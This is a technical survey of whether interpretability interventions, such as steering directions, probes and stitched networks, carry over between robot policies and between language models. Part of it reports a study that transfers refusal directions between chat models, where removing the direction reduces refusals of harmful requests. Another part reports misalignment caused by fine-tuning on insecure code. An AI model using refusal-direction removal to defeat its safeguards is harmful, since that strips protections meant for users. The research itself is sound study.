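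In robot policies, too, being able to decode information from activations does not guarantee that editing them will change behavior as intended. Linear probes identify the task almost perfectly from the activations of both GR00T N1.5 and OpenVLA-OFT. Grant and colleagues replaced the instruction with filler words, then added to the activations, at each position, the average difference that the real instruction makes. This raised GR00T N1.5's successes from 3 to 93 out of 100, but OpenVLA-OFT's only from 6 to 8 out of 30, although OpenVLA-OFT succeeded all 30 times with the real instruction. A probe can identify many LIBERO tasks from the picture alone, which may be one reason its accuracy is a poor predictor of the edit's effect.

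The guarantee also weakens quickly when CKA is below 1. Yamins and Nayebi prove a bound on how much of one representation's variance can remain after the best rotation and rescaling of the other. As a share of the total, it is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2r\,(1-\mathrm{CKA})}{d_{\text{eff}}}},$$

where $d_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective number of directions in the representation being matched and $r$ is at most the number of frames minus one. With 300 frames and 25 effective directions, a CKA of 0.99 guarantees only that the leftover is below 49%. Guaranteeing less than 1% would take a CKA of about 0.999996. This is a worst case, and typical leftovers will be much smaller. But even 1% of the variance is enough to hold the gripper decision in $(10a,b)$.

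### Do hard tasks force networks to agree?

Yamins and Nayebi set out to formalise contravariance theory, which starts from the idea that a harder task has fewer solutions, so two networks that solve it must be more alike. Besides the result on adjacent layers described earlier, they prove that if two networks match up to a linear map at their last layer, and no layer contains redundant neurons, then the individual neurons in earlier layers match as well, with exceptions that are vanishingly rare among all possible weights. The two networks would then also respond alike to matching interventions, because their neurons and connections match.

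The condition about redundant neurons rules out exactly the two-copies example. Without it, raw CKA can be misleadingly low as well as misleadingly high. Yamins and Nayebi construct one network with $M$ copies of a first signal and one copy of a second, and another with the numbers reversed. Both compute the same function, but if the signals are uncorrelated and equally strong, their CKA is

$$\frac{2M}{M^2+1}.$$

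CKA is 0.20 for ten copies and 0.02 for a hundred, so a low CKA does not prove that an intervention will fail to replicate.

For transformers, the theory gives a linear match between residual streams and a match between individual neurons only inside the feed-forward blocks. These results cover networks with ReLU or softplus units, but Llama 2's feed-forward blocks use neither. The bigger doubt is whether robot policy models use most of their width. Yamins and Nayebi argue that large models probably do, since adding capacity keeps improving them. That may be true of pretraining on a large part of the internet, but fine-tuning on LIBERO's forty tasks constrains a 7-billion-parameter model much less. In OpenVLA-OFT, 92% of feature removals made no difference, which suggests a lot of redundancy.

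*Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (Potter, Eisape and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation between geometry and behaviour in 276 pairs of language models that played games with each other. Pairs with higher CKA cooperated better. In a game where one model guesses a secret word from the other's hint, correct guesses rose by about 66% from the least to the most similar pairs. More similar pairs also wrote less original stories. The correlation held after controlling for model size and differences in performance. But in 23 of the 276 pairs, a model played with itself, so the partners shared the whole network and not just its geometry. The study didn't alter any activations, so it supports using CKA to predict ordinary behaviour rather than the effects of edits.

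### When geometry is fair evidence

Geometry and behaviour together can support a prediction about interventions. Suppose two policies give the same output for every input $x$, and a single linear map $T$ turns the first policy's activations into the second's:

$$h'(x)=T\,h(x),\qquad F'(T\,h(x))=F(h(x)).$$

If the scene now changes slightly, the first policy's activation changes by some small amount $\dot h$ and the second's by $T\dot h$. Since the outputs must still agree,

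$$J'\,T\,\dot h=J\,\dot h .$$

The two policies therefore respond identically to any small push that imitates a change the scenes produce. In the two-copies example, every natural change moves both copies together, so adding 1 to both had the same effect in all three models. No scene erases one copy and keeps the other, so the effect of doing that may differ between models.

One way to estimate the left-object direction is to take the average difference between activations for scenes with the target on the left and scenes with it on the right. A small step in this direction is close to a natural change in the activations. If two policies output nearly the same actions on the same frames, and a linear map fitted on some episodes predicts one policy's activations from the other's on new episodes, it is reasonable to expect corresponding steps to produce similar first actions. The map must be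 accurate along this direction in particular, because a map that fits well on average can still be inaccurate there.

The expectation is much weaker for removing single neurons or features, for large steering multiples, and for injecting one task's activations into another. It is also weaker for success rates, because small differences can grow over time. Even two functions that differ by less than 1% on every recorded frame can have quite different slopes between frames, and the effect of an intervention depends on those slopes.

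If an experiment replaces the complete state at one layer of a single-stream policy with the state from another frame, the later layers compute the action for that other frame. Two policies that behave alike must therefore respond alike to this intervention, whatever their geometry, so their agreement is not evidence of a shared mechanism. Most experiments instead replace only some positions or one part of the network, which creates combinations of activations that no frame produces.

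For a single action, there is little need to infer the effect from a similarity score. Running the policy twice on the same recorded frame with the same starting noise, once with the activation $h$ and once with $h+\varepsilon v$ for a small $\varepsilon$, produces two actions whose difference, divided by $\varepsilon$, approximates $Jv$.

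## Carrying an intervention from one model to another

Measuring $Jv$ in two policies is a fair comparison only if the two pushes correspond. To find corresponding pushes, a researcher can feed the same inputs to both models and fit a linear map that predicts model B's activations from model A's:

$$h_B \approx W h_A + b.$$

A change $v$ in A then corresponds to $Wv$ in B. The offset $b$ cancels, because a change is a difference between two activations. The test applies both changes and compares what they do to the outputs:

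$$\Delta_A = F_A(h_A+v)-F_A(h_A),\qquad \Delta_B = F_B(h_B+Wv)-F_B(h_B).$$

Unlike a CKA score, the result depends on both $W$ and the layers that produce the output.

In the earlier models with two copies of one signal, the activations are $(a,a)$ on every input, so the data don't determine how to translate a change in one copy alone. Ridge regression, the usual way to fit $W$, penalises large weights and so splits such a change evenly, turning $(-a,0)$ into $(-a/2,-a/2)$. If A's output uses the first copy and B's uses the second, erasing the first copy in A lowers A's output by $a$, but the carried change lowers B's by only $a/2$, so the test detects the difference.

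The test can also miss a mismatch. If A averages its copies, its output also falls by $a/2$, and the models appear to agree. Carrying the erasure from B to A reveals the mismatch, because B's output stays the same while A's falls by $a/2$. The test is therefore worth running in both directions.

### True and false maps

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) applies the test to Pythia language models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. It covers four pairs of layers, each with a map from a smaller model to a larger one. The researchers fitted each map on half of 240 short text passages and tested it on the other half. They ran 480 interventions per pair. In each one, they added an activation difference at one token position in the smaller model, added the mapped difference in the larger model, and recorded how the predictions changed. They then repeated the procedure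 with maps they knew to be wrong. The table gives medians over the four pairs.

| Map | Fit ($R^2$) | CKA | Correlation of effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| True map | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| True map, randomly rotated | −0.96 | 0.61 | −0.01 |
| Fitted on shuffled pairs | −0.04 | 0.61 | 0.00 |
| Fitted on disjoint text | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| Fitted to random numbers with B's covariance | −0.04 | 0.61 | 0.00 |
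| Fitted to an untrained B | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

The rotated map's fit is easy to explain. After a random rotation in many dimensions, the prediction $\hat Y$ is unrelated to the target $Y$, so their sizes add up in the error:

$$R^2 \approx 1-\frac{\lVert Y\rVert^2+\lVert\hat Y\rVert^2}{\lVert Y\rVert^2}=-\frac{\lVert\hat Y\rVert^2}{\lVert Y\rVert^2}.$$

This is close to −1 when the prediction varies about as much as the target.

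A correlation threshold of 0.2 accepted the true map in all four pairs and rejected the false maps in all 20 cases. Accepting any map with either a fit or CKA above 0.5 would have accepted false maps in 12 of those 20 cases.

A good fit also doesn't guarantee that a map will carry an intervention's effects. The map fitted on disjoint text, which presumably means that the two models read different passages, explained 65% of the variance but carried no effects. It may have captured something that doesn't depend on the content, such as the very large activations many language models produce at the first token. In ESM-2, a family of protein models, the true maps explained only 47% of the variance, but the correlation of effects rounded to 1.00.

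An earlier version of the experiment overwrote every position with one averaged vector, which pushed both models towards the same frequent words whatever the vector contained. A control using random tokens then scored 0.70, while the genuine pair scored only 0.39. The same problem could easily occur with robots. If any strong intervention makes two robot arms sag or stop, their responses will correlate whatever the intervention contains. Subtracting each model's average response over many different interventions removes this shared response.

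### Stitching two networks together

Model stitching runs the front of one network, passes its activations through a fitted layer, and feeds the result to the back of another network. Both networks stay frozen. With $f_{\le i}$ for the first $i$ layers of one network and $g_{>j}$ for the layers after layer $j$ of the other, the hybrid is

$$g_{>j}\big(T(f_{\le i}(x))\big),$$

where $T$ is usually an affine map. If the hybrid does the task well, the back half can use the front half's representation. Almudévar and Ortega's experiments with hybrid image networks were of this kind.

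Researchers can train $T$ to match the activations that the back half normally receives, or to make the hybrid's final answers correct. Training on the answers gives $T$ more freedom. According to *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* (Smith, Mannering and Marcu, 2025) found that networks trained to rely on different visual cues could still be stitched together. For example, if a bowl is the only red object in every training scene, one robot policy might find it by colour and another by shape. $T$ can then translate "red" into "bowl-shaped", and the hybrid will work in those scenes but fail when a red mug is also on the table.

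The invariance-aware version uses artificial images to test for such differences. For each training image, an optimiser starts from noise and adjusts the pixels until the front network's activation nearly matches the one for the original image. The back network may still respond to the two images very differently. The researchers train $T$ on the artificial images, using the back network's responses to them as the target, and test the hybrid on ordinary images. If the two networks ignore different changes to an image, the hybrid agrees less with the back network.

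Image classifiers trained to resist adversarial images were less similar to ordinary classifiers under this method than standard stitching had suggested. The method has to use the back network's responses as the training target rather than the correct labels, because both images have the same label.

*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) shows that kernel alignment, the quantity behind CKA, can bound the error after stitching. But any two of the two-copies models stitch together perfectly, so stitching complements the intervention test but doesn't replace it.

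### Steering directions in language models

Most of the evidence on carrying interventions comes from language models. In the largest study, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, used 11 chat models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. In each they computed a refusal direction, the average activation on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones. Adding it makes a model refuse harmless requests. They carried each direction into the other models and measured how much of the target's own effect it reproduced:

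$$\text{recovery}=\frac{E_{\text{carried}}-E_0}{E_{\text{native}}-E_0},$$

where $E_0$ is the refusal rate without steering and $E_{\text{native}}$ the rate with the target's own direction. For removal, which takes the direction out of every layer, $E$ is the drop in refusals of harmful requests.

| Direction and map | Recovery when adding | Recovery when removing |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal, map fitted on ordinary questions | 54% | 71% |
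| Refusal, ordinary questions plus harmful and harmless requests | 102% | 82% |
| Refusal, ordinary questions plus similar requests from other datasets | 88% | 78% |
| Refusal, school maths problems only | 2% | 4% |
| Random source direction, ordinary questions | 0% | 2% |
| Random direction in the target | 1% | −1% |

The average CKA between these models is 0.84 at mid-depth, whichever map carries the direction, so CKA could not have predicted whether the recovery would be 2% or 102%. Armstrong and colleagues attribute the difference to coverage, meaning how much the inputs used to fit the map vary along the direction it has to carry. For a direction $\delta$ and centred source activations $X$, they define

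$$c=\frac{\lVert \delta\,(X^\top X+\lambda I)^{-1}X^\top X\rVert}{\lVert\delta\rVert},$$

where $\lambda$ is the ridge penalty. The score is 1 if the data cover the direction fully and 0 if the activations never vary along it. In the two-copies example with a very small penalty, it is 1 for adding to both copies and 0.71 for changing one. Across the refusal experiments, directions with a score of at least 0.95 recovered 99% on average, and those below 0.8 recovered 4%.

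Sixteen harmful and sixteen harmless requests were enough to raise the average recovery to 102%. But the same 32 requests are also enough to build a direction directly in the target model, with a recovery of 97%. Carrying a refusal direction over from another model therefore saves little work, and is mainly useful as evidence that the two models correspond.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, carried directions for truthfulness and sentiment between Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, using maps fitted on neutral text. The carried directions had 44–93% of the steering effect of the target model's own directions. Carried probes kept 81–91% of the target probe's above-chance performance, so steering may transfer less well than a successful probe transfer suggests.

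Probes and steering directions also need different formulas. A steering direction is a change in the activation, so it goes forward as $W_{A\to B}\,v$. A probe in A computes $w^\top h_A$, and B doesn't have $h_A$. Substituting the estimate $h_A\approx W_{B\to A}h_B$ gives

$$w^\top h_A \approx \big(W_{B\to A}^\top w\big)^\top h_B,$$

up to a constant, so the probe for B is $W_{B\to A}^\top w$. Mistakes with the offset are possible too. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) writes the carried steering vector as the mapped vector plus the map's offset, which would add the same extra push to every direction.

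When the map is a pure rotation, the formulas for probes and steering directions give the same vector. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, use rotations, but compare what the later layers do with an activation rather than the activations themselves. For each word, they average $J$ over many contexts and compute the direction that most increases the model's tendency to produce it. They then rotate one model's word directions onto another's. They tested the rotations on held-out words across 56 pairs of language models, measuring how pushing along each rotated direction changed the probabilities of 2,499 other words. The rotation was about 92% as accurate as the best linear map, and maps fitted on shuffled words failed.

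Murphy and Brostow also carried the difference between "elephant" and "dog" from a text-only Llama model into the image positions of Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model. In composites of two photos of the same object, they applied the difference to only one half, and in 92% of tests Qwen3-VL named the new object only in that half. This is encouraging for robot policies built on vision-language models, although naming an object is very different from reaching for it. Some self-supervised vision models resembled language models in their activations but not in these directions, so models can have one kind of similarity without the other.

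### When the carried direction fails

Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned four small language models on insecure code, after which the models inserted code into answers to unrelated questions. Subtracting a direction carried over from another model reduced the number of such answers by 13 to 46 out of 115 in 6 of the 12 directed pairs. In all six, however, a random direction or one at right angles to the carried direction did about as well. When the direction came from the same model, these controls had almost no effect in three of the four cases.

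This may be because the maps made the carried vectors too long. Syed made the control vectors the same length, and adding a long enough vector in any direction may disrupt a model's usual behavior. The maps were also fitted on only 115 prompts. Whatever the cause, the reduction in unwanted code is not evidence that the direction itself transferred.

Replacing a whole activation is harder than adding a direction. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, trained small networks to translate one model's activation for a question into another's. In three pairs of models, the translation was closest to the correct question out of 20 in 45–50% of cases, compared with 5% by chance. But when he inserted the translated activation into the second model and generated text, only one pair showed an effect. In that pair, the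 text matched the right question in 23.3% of trials, compared with none for a wrong question. With 30 trials per pair and random sampling of the text, a weak effect in the other two could have gone unnoticed.

Measuring recovery also requires that the target's own direction works. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) cites an experiment by Agarwal in which the win rates were 71.0% with carried directions, 68.0% with the targets' own directions and 65.7% at baseline. The targets' own directions gained only 2.3 points over the baseline, and dividing by so small a gain would make the recovery figure almost meaningless. Armstrong and colleagues left out targets whose own refusal direction had too little effect.

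### Shared dictionaries

Sparse autoencoders can also be transferred between models. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) fitted maps in both directions between a small and a large model of the same family. To use the small model's autoencoder on the large one, they map the large model's activation down, apply the autoencoder and map the result back up. The transferred autoencoder is much worse than one trained on the large model, partly because its output can span only as many independent directions as the small model has. From the 2-billion to the 9-billion-parameter Gemma, it left 21–42% of the variance unexplained. However, using it as a starting point for further training reduced the computation needed by 30–50% at high accuracy.

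The same maps transferred steering vectors that change the response language, but the transferred vectors worked well for some languages and poorly for others. Hybrids of the two models always predicted text worse than the smaller model did alone.

A more ambitious approach is to train one dictionary for several models. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) does this for vision models, giving each its own encoder and decoder but a common set of features, so feature 2,000 in one model corresponds to feature 2,000 in the others. However, training rewards features that reconstruct activations, whether or not later layers use them. To find out whether a shared feature has the same causal role in two policies, a researcher would still have to change it in both and compare the effects.

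### An experiment with two robot policies

No published study seems to have transferred a steering direction from one robot policy to another. The closest is *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (2026), which transferred a direction from simulation to a real robot but used only one policy. In a simulated test, the direction raised the share of steps on which the policy reasoned before acting to 20–100%, depending on steering strength. With random vectors, the share was 3% or less.

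The experiment is feasible with existing tools. OpenVLA-OFT and $\pi_{0.5}$ are good candidates because both control the same simulated arm in LIBERO and both output continuous movements. An experimenter could record several hundred episodes, feed the same frames and instructions to both policies, and fit $W$ on half of the episodes. The image positions of the two language models are a convenient place to start. To find the steering direction, the experimenter could render pairs of scenes that differ only in whether the bowl is on the left or the right, and average the difference in OpenVLA-OFT's activations across pairs. The frames used to fit $W$ must include bowls on both sides, or $W$ won't cover this direction.

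On the held-out episodes, a researcher can add the direction to OpenVLA-OFT and its mapped version to $\pi_{0.5}$. They can then run each policy's first eight actions from a saved simulator state, with and without the intervention, and measure how many centimetres it moves the gripper.

| Comparison in $\pi_{0.5}$ | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Its own left–right direction | Whether there is an effect to recover |
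| Random directions of the same length | Whether any push would do |
| Random directions within the main principal components | Whether any push along commonly used directions would do |
| Direction carried by a rotated map | Whether the particular correspondence matters |
| Direction carried by a wrong-task map | Whether the map matches more than progress through a task |

The control using random directions within the main components comes from *SteerCheck* (2026), which uses the top eight components. It is stricter than using ordinary random directions, which in 2,048 dimensions lie mostly where activations hardly vary and may have little effect. The rotation should stay within the main components for the same reason. The wrong-task map pairs OpenVLA-OFT's frames from one task with $\pi_{0.5}$'s frames from another at the same relative time. It may fit well, as the map on disjoint text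 did, because both policies track how far the task has progressed.

Testing a single steering direction is not enough, because a random displacement in three dimensions lies within 60 degrees of the right one a quarter of the time, so a false map would often look roughly correct. Testing left–right, near–far and up–down together lowers that chance to about 1.6%, if the three results are independent. Correlation also ignores size, so a map that halved every displacement could still score 1. Studies should therefore report the displacements along with the correlation.

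### Complications from action formats and denoising

The original OpenVLA would need a different measurement because its actions are binned. If the 256 bins span 5 cm, each is about 0.2 mm wide, and a small intervention may not change the chosen bin. Averaging the bin values, weighted by their probabilities, gives an output that changes smoothly. An intervention that changes the first of an action's seven tokens can also alter the later ones through that first token. Feeding in the same earlier tokens with and without the intervention separates this indirect effect from the direct one.

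Some interventions depend on how a policy represents actions. In *Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention* (Chan and Kao, 2026), a user guides the arm by intervening on the action tokens, which raised success on a drawer-closing task from 10.0% to 72.5%. A flow-matching policy has no such tokens, so no map between activations can transfer this intervention to it.

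In $\pi_{0.5}$, the image positions receive no input from the action expert, so they are free of noise, and using the same starting noise with and without the push is enough to isolate its effect. The effect of a push inside the expert also depends on how many denoising steps it is applied at. If the push changes the predicted velocity by $u$ each time, applying it at all ten steps shifts the action by about $u$, but applying it at a single step shifts the action by only about $u/10$, apart from its influence on later steps. In GR00T N1.5, which takes four steps, a push at a single step would shift the action by about $u/4$.

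The expert's activations also change during denoising, so each step may need its own map. Steps in two flow-matching policies should be matched by the share of noise remaining, which pairs the sixth of ten equal steps with the third of four. The policies generally can't start from identical noise because they generate different numbers of actions. Averaging each frame's activations over several noise samples before fitting $W$ keeps random effects of the noise from being fitted as differences between scenes.
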